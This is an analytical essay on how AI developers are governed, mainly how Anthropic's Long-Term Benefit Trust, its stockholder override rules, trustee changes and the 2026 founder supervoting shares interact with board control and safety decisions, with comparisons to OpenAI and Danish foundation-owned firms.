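Foundations control many Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies, although economists might expect them to do badly because a foundation has no owners pressing it for profit. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed their managers less often and survived longer than others.

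Foundation-owned companies probably survive partly because founders are more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one, and partly because a foundation with a duty to keep control will turn down takeovers that would end other companies' independence. These studies still count against the idea that a company must decline if investors can't replace its board. They provide much less evidence about guardians who want to restrain a business, since most Danish foundations want theirs to prosper. Long survival is also not clearly a good sign for an AI developer whose mission might one day require it to stop.

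The most useful finding for OpenAI is that Danish companies controlled by foundations did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) measured this separation partly by checking whether the same people sat on both boards. The result could have other explanations, but a separate board may find it easier to judge managers as an outside owner would. That reasoning applies to safety as much as to profit, and it counts against the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

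## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors do not sit on its board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's business. Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of the OpenAI Charter, according to Time. They had worked under OpenAI's nonprofit model and chose a different one when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

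### Why the founders chose a trust

The founders first made Anthropic a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in May 2024 that this gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". That status also did not determine who the directors should be. In an ordinary company the investors would decide, and by then Amazon and Google had put about $6 billion into Anthropic.

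A controlling nonprofit would have settled that question, but it would have required large concessions from investors. OpenAI's investors had to accept capped profits and a board that owed them nothing. Anthropic wanted to look dependable and to have a board that still answered to its stockholders. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI adviser who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* that stability was key for the founders. They therefore gave the mission's representatives an indirect role in management. The trustees elect directors, who run the company under the usual PBC rules. Anthropic calls the Trust "a different kind of stockholder".

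Anthropic's founders had the idea for the Trust long before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In 2021, they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for their first funding round, the Series A. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. The Trust replaced the committee when the Series C round closed in 2023, some months before OpenAI's crisis.

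Anthropic had also reworded its stated public benefit by then. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate of incorporation promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions promised to develop it for humanity's "long term benefit". Under the new wording, trustees are expected to look further ahead, but they have no firmer test of whether the company is succeeding.

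During the weekend after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

### Electing directors without managing the company

The Trust has places for five trustees, who hold no equity and are paid only for their time, as Anthropic said when it announced a new trustee in July 2026. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Each term lasts a year, which Morley and colleagues say makes the trustees reassess one another often.

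The trustees' power comes from the Class T stock, which let them elect one of five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Anthropic had promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Under the certificate, the trustees would gain the right to elect a third director on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The board must therefore have made that determination around March 2024, and fundraising brought the majority forward by two and a half years. The rule was sensible because the trustees' power grew as the company took on more investors with reasons to resist them. Preferred stockholders, who are mainly investors, elected one of the other two directors, and holders of voting common stock elected the other.

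The trustees also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. For example, Anthropic must tell them five calendar days before it sells or transfers stock carrying half or more of the votes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' commitments on his blog AI Lab Watch, tentatively wished that the threshold were 2%. With the threshold at half, a buyer could build up a large stake through smaller purchases without triggering this notice. Five days is also very little time for trustees with other jobs to hire advisers and decide whether to replace directors.

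Anthropic expects the directors to make "the decisions of consequence" and the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. It designed the Trust for extreme events. For example, the trustees might make sure the company's leaders have good reason to test a dangerous model properly, even if a competitor gets to market first. A spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even once it had elected three directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) describes the same limit in Anthropic's listing prospectus.

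This is true but less reassuring for a chief executive than it seems. Three directors are a majority on a board of five, enough to dismiss him. The trustees can elect directors who favour dismissal and remove any they elected who don't. Hadfield thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too. It would require both trustees and directors to act rather than a board alone, which protects Amodei from a hasty decision but also gives him more time to organise against a well-founded one.

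The trustees' mandate is also more favourable to investors than that of OpenAI's old board. OpenAI's nonprofit directors owed their duty to the mission alone, while the trustees must see that Anthropic balances its mission with the interests of its stockholders and of the people it affects. A trustee could argue that Anthropic should give up most of its revenue for safety, but would have to explain why that was a responsible balance.

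### The stockholders' override

Stockholders can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic said this would take "sufficiently large supermajorities", which would rise as the Trust's power grew, but it gave no figures. In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate from Delaware and published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders had two ways to change or end the Trust, and both became harder in November 2025.

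| Approval needed to change the Trust | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or a single vote of all stock with general voting rights | 75% | 85% |

Non-voting preferred stock doesn't count under either method, and the Trust's own Class T stock doesn't count in the single vote. Large investors therefore have a say only through shares that carry votes. Stein-Perlman tried to work out who held which shares and concluded that public information wasn't enough, partly because only some Series C shares had votes.

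An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose that out of every 100 votes, the founders have 20, the Series A investors 10, other preferred stockholders 50, and employees and other common stockholders 20. Before November 2025, separate votes could change the Trust with just over 10 founder votes, 5 Series A votes and 25 other preferred votes, or just over 40 in total. From November 2025, separate votes need 15, 5 and 37.5, or 57.5 in total. A single vote would need 75 before the change and 85 after it. The 20 votes of employees and other common stockholders count only in a single vote.

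Under the original rules for separate votes, three ordinary majorities were enough. Stein-Perlman wrote that if Anthropic's talk of supermajorities referred to these rules, it was "odd and misleading". The thresholds also rose later than Anthropic's description implied. The Trust gained the right to elect most of the board in November 2024, but for the first year after that it was protected only by the lower thresholds.

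Which groups must agree to the override matters more than the percentages required. Investors can't win the separate votes without most of the founders' stock, and they can't win the single vote if the founders hold more than 15% of the votes and stay united. Fried and Reiter value the override as a way for investors to discipline guardians, but under this certificate investors would normally need the founders' support. The override would be of little use to investors who wanted the company to drop a safety commitment if the founders refused. It would be most useful in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, when the largest investor and the chief executive, who was also a founder, both opposed the board.

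Any change to the certificate's provisions on the Trust also needs the support of at least 75% of the directors. That means four directors on a board of five, or six on a board of seven, the size of Anthropic's board in 2026. If the Trust has elected four of the seven, at least three of those four must agree to weaken the Trust, and the trustees could replace them if they found out in time.

But the board vote may not fully protect the Trust. Some of the Trust's terms are in a separate Trust Agreement, which Stein-Perlman could not see. Morley and colleagues write that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the other main contracts all use the same process for important changes. In their account, a supermajority of stockholders is sufficient by itself, and they don't mention a board vote.

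### Is the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman had made his main criticism shortly before he saw these figures, in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). He argued that what Anthropic had published did not rule out that the Trust would lose its powers as soon as it displeased stockholders. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach the threshold for an override. They might never have to use it, because trustees who expected an override would avoid provoking them. Anthropic could easily have published the threshold, so he thought it was probably withholding the number because it would look bad.

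The word "powerless" annoyed some readers. One replied that the word should apply only if investors could easily stop the Trust from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman. The first reader thought not, because the dismissal might have worked in slightly different circumstances, and noted that prediction markets had often given Altman less than a 50% chance of a quick return. A third answered that those odds showed only how little the traders knew. The third reader seems right, since the traders may not have known how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

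Another reader suggested that Anthropic might be hiding the Trust's strength rather than its weakness. After OpenAI's crisis, customers and investors could have been alarmed to learn how much power a few outsiders had. This is plausible, but Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence and about investors who disliked it, which a company trying to hide the Trust's strength would not do.

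Anthropic and its lawyers defend the override as a precaution in an experiment. Nobody had tried this kind of trust in an AI company before, and Anthropic wrote that such things are rarely right the first time. If the trustees turned out to be reckless and nobody could remove them, investors would have had good reason to stay away. The possibility of an override also encourages trustees to choose directors they can defend to the founders and most investors. But the same pressure works against the mission when the trustees are right. The lawyers respond to this problem by pointing to the rising thresholds, on the theory that the company would need less freedom to experiment as its technology became more powerful.

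Stein-Perlman had also worried that Anthropic and some of its stockholders could enforce the Trust in court. He later reported being told that this right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. This makes an attack on the Trust by investors less likely. But if the trustees did too little for the mission, the right to sue them would belong to the company and its investors, who might not object.

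After checking the shareholdings as best he could, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the override thresholds "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least let an outsider he trusted read it. His original title was too strong, because the trustees have votes that nobody can take away without the founders' support or a very large majority. His argument about the threat of an override is harder to dismiss, because if trustees chose a more compliant director to avoid one, outsiders would see only an ordinary appointment.

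### Late appointments and changing trustees

The trustees were slow to use the power they had. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in July 2023 that the founders were handing control of the board to outside experts. The Trust was supposed to elect its first director that autumn, but Anthropic didn't announce the choice of Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, until the end of May 2024.

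By January 2026 the trustees had also appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. They then appointed Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's appointees a majority on the board, according to *Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors*, a repost of the company's announcement. The other three directors were Yasmin Razavi, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

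The Trust had been entitled to a majority since November 2024, so the trustees left at least one of their seats empty for more than a year. Good directors are hard to find, and nobody has shown that the company obstructed the trustees. But until they filled the seats, directors whom the Trust had not chosen could block its appointees without an override. Stein-Perlman had worried that investors would take away the trustees' votes, but in this case the Trust had less influence because the trustees had not used all of them.

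The four directors they eventually chose have run large businesses or worked at the top of government, and none has made a career in AI safety. They are probably better prepared for a boardroom fight than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. They are also likely to depend heavily on Anthropic's staff when judging whether a model is dangerous.

The Trust's own membership has changed even more. In December 2023 Jason Matheny left to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, which he ran. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to a statement quoted in the comments on *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. For some time only three trustees remained. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar,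 a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining and that Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson were leaving.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
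| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and public policy | January 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics, Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | |

Lists of the trustees published in 2026 disagree mainly because Cuéllar left within months of Bernanke's arrival. The July announcement named Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported on 21 October that Stubbs had joined Bernanke and Fontaine, among others. Later that month, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, still listed Shah as chair. Together these reports suggest the Trust had four members in late October 2026, with one seat apparently vacant. When Bernanke joined, the company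 said it planned to appoint a fifth trustee, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

Judging by the announced changes, the Trust has not had all five trustees since December 2023. It had only three when Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $965 billion the month before. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could have chosen most of Anthropic's board.

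Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. Anthropic said that the trustees would choose his successor in the usual way. There is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee, but his move shows a gap in the idea of "financially disinterested" trustees. They can't own Anthropic's stock while they serve, but they can later take a senior and presumably well-paid job there. Trustees who might want such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives who could offer it. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would remove most of the problem.

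No professional AI safety researcher has served on the Trust since Christiano left. The current trustees have experience in financial crises, national security, health and science, all of which matter to how society copes with AI. They are less equipped to judge whether a particular safety test was convincing. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which suggests that few people have both the technical background and the willingness to do this work.

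### The trustees' part in safety decisions

Anthropic has given the trustees some duties beyond choosing directors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes how the company assesses and tries to limit catastrophic risks from its models. Under the July 2026 version, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Trust, so the trustees ordinarily receive the report after the executives have approved it.

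The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A company may concede that its model is dangerous but argue that withholding it would achieve little, because competitors' models create similar dangers anyway. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The exception is well chosen because every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, so the argument could justify nearly anything, and executives trying to keep up with competitors will find it especially attractive.

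The approval right is closer to a veto than anything in the Class T stock, but its scope depends on the word "major". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the rule as covering decisions "partly based" on marginal risk, which would include many more cases. The executives approve the report that sets out the reasoning, so they have a lot of influence over how important the marginal risk argument appears.

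An April 2026 policy revision let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report, gave them the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and required the company to brief them regularly, according to Anthropic (2026). The right to request a review may be the most useful, because trustees without a technical background need someone independent to check the company's evidence. But the trustees could lose these rights more easily than the right to elect directors. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, whereas a change to the Class T stock needs the votes of the founders and investors.

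OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release for any safety reason, but most of the people who could weaken that committee also direct OpenAI's business. Anthropic's trustees have a narrower right to object but are more independent of the company's board.

The trustees' influence may be mostly informal. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than nearly all human experts. It gave nearly 50 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, preview access so that they could strengthen their defences, and it later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic said it would wait for "highly robust safeguards" before making the model widely available.

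The trustees reportedly encouraged this limited release. If so, they were advising Anthropic's leaders on a critical decision, which the company says is their role. But the company had strong reasons of its own for caution, since criminals could have used a public version to attack its customers. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the trustees asked for a delay that managers opposed.

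### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances from the US government that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026) reports. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the measures was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

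Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, attributes this resistance to "leadership conviction, not corporate form", because Anthropic had a thinner structure than OpenAI but a leader willing to risk the company's existence.

He is probably right that the Trust did not cause the refusal. Trustees have no formal power over contracts, and their appointees may not yet have had a majority on the board in February. They could only advise Amodei, or replace directors if they objected to how the board handled the matter. Amodei was already resisting, so they had no obvious reason to replace directors.

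The dispute is a poor test of the Trust, though, because the Trust's main purpose is to act when the company's leaders want to put the mission aside, and here the chief executive was defending it. A better test would be a case in which Amodei wanted to accept the government's terms and the trustees thought he shouldn't. Anthropic designed the Trust to outlast its founders, and it might matter a great deal under the next leader even if it looks unnecessary under a determined one.

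The structure may also have helped without anyone using it. A chief executive who turns down a powerful customer needs a board that will not dismiss him for it. At Anthropic, PBC law let the directors weigh the public's interest against the lost business, and outside investors could not elect a board majority to replace them. The founders chose that arrangement because of their convictions, so it is hard to say how much those convictions would have achieved in an ordinary company.

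The comparison with OpenAI is also limited because Goldblatt can observe only public resistance. A company that negotiated privately or found the government's terms acceptable would look the same as one that gave in.

Goldblatt is more convincing when he argues that some government pressure is too strong for any private company to resist, however its board is chosen. The Trust's rules protect Anthropic's directors from investors, but the Pentagon is not an investor, and it can pressure the company without the power to vote out a director. The appeals court's majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Trustees who cared about how the military used Claude would want the company to keep that ability.

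## Anthropic's founders, Trust and public investors after the 2026 listing

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The Trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board. But in the months before the listing, the company gave new votes to its seven co-founders, who now cast 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder questions, and to its employees, who have votes on a few special questions.

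Ordinary shares would not have given the founders this much power. Anthropic had sold so much stock that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, and the other six founders held roughly equal stakes (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). In August, Weinberg and Pau reported that the company wanted to give the founders new votes to balance the Trust's powers. Cuéllar's departure had just left the Trust with three of its five members.

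### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's prospectus sets out five classes of common stock. The table combines descriptions from NDTV Profit and the blog thezvi, which reviewed the prospectus closely.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited special matters | No |
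| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon, and the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If Google or Amazon sells Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally becomes Class A and gains a vote.

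Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 100,000 shares has about 100 times the votes of a colleague who has pledged 1,000, and a recent recruit who has pledged none has almost no say. The founders' earliest colleagues have had the most time to build up shares to pledge, so they probably hold most of the Class E votes.

### How the founders cast their vote

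Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The continuing founders have one vote each and decide by majority how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore direct all 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The other three cannot split off their part. Anthropic acknowledges that people often call Benjamin Mann a co-founder, but he is not a member.

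Issuing new stock does not dilute Founder LLC's vote. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, their holders would still have 49.9% of the general votes, and each share would count for half as much.

The founders also own Class A stock. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, published before the final pricing, put their combined holding after the sale at about 22% of the class. Adding 22% of Class A's 49.9% of the votes to the Class F votes gives the founders about 61% if all seven vote the same way. Astera gives a total of 51.1% but doesn't explain it. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they could not change the result of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

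Under the plan that The Information reported in September and Business Standard summarised in *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), the Class F share would last only as long as at least three of the seven founders kept a minimum number of shares. If the majority rule still applied with only three founders left, two people would control 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes. The Class E stock expires along with the Class F share.

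The Information compared the arrangement to the one that keeps Palantir's founders in control. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its structure as a whole had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the comparison is about founder control and Palantir has nothing like the Trust.

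### The board after the listing

The Trust elects and can remove four of the board's seven directors, while Founder LLC has enough votes to decide who fills the other three seats. However, Jesse Fried, the Harvard co-author of the paper on mission guardians, told DT Next for *Corporate experiment* that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule the Trust's choice for one of its four seats. DT Next doesn't name the committee or say who else has to agree.

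This rule matters because the Trust's majority is only one seat. If the founders kept the Trust's preferred candidate out of the special seat, the Trust would have three directors of its own choosing, the founders would have three, and the seventh would probably be a compromise candidate. One board seat was vacant in September. A vacancy among the Trust's four seats would leave the sides tied at three each, and a tied motion fails.

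The Trust's appointees probably agreed to the new rule. The earlier certificate required 75% of the directors, meaning at least five of the six then in office, to approve any change to its provisions on the Trust. At most three of those six could have held seats other than the Trust's four, so if the new rule counted as such a change, at least two of the Trust's appointees must have voted for it.

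Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both Trust appointees, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*. Reed Hastings, also a Trust appointee, is the lead independent director, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. The trustees are not directors, but Weinberg and Pau report that they often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy. They should therefore know more about what the directors are hearing than they would through their formal rights alone.

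Because the Trust can elect a majority of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company". Such companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. The Trust's power over the board is meant to keep a check on the founders, but it also allows a founder to help pick nominees.

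Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve staggered three-year terms. Companies adopted staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. On a seven-seat board, investors could win no more than two or three seats at any annual meeting, and Delaware's default rule would let them remove directors between elections only for cause. As long as the Trust elects four directors, staggered terms add little protection, because investors could not win a majority anyway. If the Trust had lost its stock by then, the terms would matter a great deal, because investors would need at least two annual meetings to take control of the board.

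### Changing or removing the Trust

According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. This fits an earlier report in The Information, which described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The employees would therefore in effect decide a dispute between the founders and the trustees over the Trust's powers.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave investors a larger role. The founders could not win the three separate votes without investors' support. Their stakes were so small that they would almost certainly have needed it for the single 85% vote too.

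| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Separate vote of 75%, or part of an 85% vote | Votes through Founder LLC, decided by a majority of its members |
| Employees | Counted only in the 85% vote | Special votes through Class E, based mainly on charity pledges |
| Investors | Two of the three separate votes, or part of the 85% vote | Not needed if founders and employees agree |

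The listing therefore shifted power to end the Trust from investors towards the founders. This weakens one of Fried and Reiter's reasons for preferring Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, which was that investors could threaten to end the Trust. The founders, who run the company the Trust is supposed to check, are now best placed to make that threat.

### If the Trust's directors want to delay a model

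Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful model, and the four directors elected by the Trust want to delay its release by three months. The chief executive wants to release it without the delay, and the other three directors agree with him. If all seven directors are present, the board votes 4–3 for the delay and the executives have to comply.

If the director in the special seat sides with management, the delay fails by the same margin. The trustees could replace that director, which would take three votes if all five trustee places were filled and they decide by simple majority. But the founders can interfere with the replacement, so a trustee who saw the disagreement coming would do better to secure that director's vote beforehand.

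The trustees may also be able to act without the board. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Trust must approve the risk report if the case for releasing a model depends heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, and three of the five trustees could refuse. The founders' 50.1% would not help the executives, because stockholders don't vote on risk reports. However, the company could rewrite the policy.

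Executives who lose such a vote are unlikely to defy it openly, but they could argue that the safety tests had resolved the directors' concerns, or that the delay covered only some customers. Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, has long experience of waiting for test results before selling a product, but he and Liddell would depend on Anthropic's staff to interpret tests of an AI model. Executives could also point to the company's prospectus. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its AI research, and that any slowdown had to cover the whole industry.

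The computing bill would add to the pressure. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages $11 billion to $16 billion a quarter. Most of those computers would still be serving customers or doing research during the delay, so the amount wasted would be much smaller, but directors would certainly hear the larger figure.

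At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, so the Trust's directors could dismiss a claim that a three-month delay would ruin the company. Their decision would probably stand unless it led to a dispute about who should run Anthropic.

### If the board wants a new chief executive

Suppose next that the four conclude Amodei has misled them about a safety test. The board again votes 4–3, this time to dismiss him as chief executive. He stays on the board, because directors cannot remove one another, and Founder LLC has enough votes to keep re-electing him. His sister remains chair unless the directors replace her in that role.

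The founders' majority would not reverse the dismissal. Founder LLC can replace the three directors outside the Trust's control, but those three had already voted against the dismissal, and Founder LLC has no vote on the other four. The founders could try to use their influence over the special seat to turn the 4–3 vote for dismissal into a 4–3 vote against it, if the rule for that seat lets them reopen an appointment the Trust has already made. If the rule applies only when the seat is being filled, they would have to wait for a vacancy.

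Otherwise the founders would have to overrule the Trust. Four of the seven would have to vote for that in Founder LLC, so the two Amodeis would need two more votes, and the employees would then have to agree. The founders could then strip the Trust of its power over the board and have a new board majority rehire Dario Amodei. If four founders sided with the board instead, he would lose the Class F votes as well as his job.

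OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023, so they threatened to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees could get what they wanted through a vote without putting the company at risk, which is an improvement. But most of them would know as little about the evidence against the chief executive as OpenAI's staff did. Weighting votes by charity pledges might help a little, since it favours people who have promised to give away the stock that would lose value in a crisis, though it would not help them judge whether Amodei had lied.

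The founders could also still leave. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and the founders are central to its work, so one who quit might take a whole team with them. A competitor with spare computers could offer to hire them, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's employees. The share price would start falling within minutes of the dismissal's announcement, whereas OpenAI's investors had only begun to reconsider their offers for its stock. Directors who wanted the dismissal to last would need a successor whom most founders could accept, ideally one of the founders. The formal rules let the Trust's directors carry out the dismissal, but it would last only as long as the founders and employees couldn't agree to reverse it, which might be a few days.

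### If outside investors want the Trust abolished

Suppose, finally, that Anthropic's shares have fallen by half and outside investors blame the Trust. Even counting employees' Class A shares on their side, these investors have about 78% of the Class A stock and 39% of the general votes. The founders have the other 61% and would outvote them. If the founders lost all their Class A shares to these investors, they would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

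To abolish the Trust, investors would have to persuade four founders and enough employees. Google and Amazon would not change this, because their Class N stock has no general vote. Investors also could not elect friendlier directors, because Founder LLC decides the three seats that the Trust doesn't.

Investors' best argument for dropping the Trust would be Anthropic's need for money. DT Next reported in the week of the listing that Anthropic expects to spend hundreds of billions on chips and data centres in its first two years as a public company. Its cash, investments and proceeds from the share sale won't cover that unless its revenue grows quickly. Investors could refuse to buy more stock unless the founders dropped the Trust, much as SoftBank made part of its payment to OpenAI depend on a new capital structure. The founders might agree if the alternative was to fall behind.

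Anthropic's most powerful investors may be Google and Amazon, although neither has a vote. Anthropic has promised to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for computing, whether or not it uses all of it. If either company threatened to delay new capacity, the founders would have to take the threat seriously. But both companies also have reason to keep Anthropic in business because they expect such large payments, and the contracts limit what they can threaten.

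Anthropic would remain a PBC if the Trust were abolished. The company said in its filing that its directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions even if somebody with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock. Those provisions are much weaker than the power to choose directors, but the listing made them easier to enforce, because stockholders can now sue if they hold $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. An investor could also use that right to argue that the directors had given too little weight to stockholders.

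### Are the founders suitable guardians?

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. The founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since. Amodei's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude suggests that at least one of them will risk a great deal of business for a principle.

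A vote shared among seven people is safer than one person's dominant vote, such as Elon Musk's at SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. But it is less of a safeguard than it looks, because two of the seven are siblings who hold the company's top jobs. The whole group has also worked closely together for years, and people who have agreed for that long may be slow to notice when their leader is wrong.

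The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long objected to founders having more votes than their financial stakes justify. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, told DT Next that the group would "wait and see" at Anthropic, but that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". The usual worry is that a founder who controls a company with 2% of its stock bears little of the loss from a bad decision. At a company with a public mission, a small stake also has an advantage, because the founder loses less by putting safety ahead of profit.

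Anthropic's founders still have a large financial stake in its share price. Each had about 243 million Class A shares at the end of September, including some stock options, worth around $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which leaves about $4 billion each. If a safety delay cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $400 million on paper, and the equity each has pledged to charity would lose another $1.6 billion in value. The trustees would lose nothing, and Anthropic reportedly pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

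Public investors knew all this and still bought the stock. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, but few asked about governance. He thought the company would choose safety over money, which might put some investors off. Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital said of the shares, "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" Investors who feel this way are unlikely to insist on better voting rights.

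People worried about safety complain instead that the founders can now overrule the body that was supposed to check them. Fried said the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority, though without fundamentally changing how the company works. That seems right for ordinary years, when the trustees can choose four directors and the founders have no reason to start a fight. But Anthropic designed the Trust for extreme events, when the founders and employees could take its power away.

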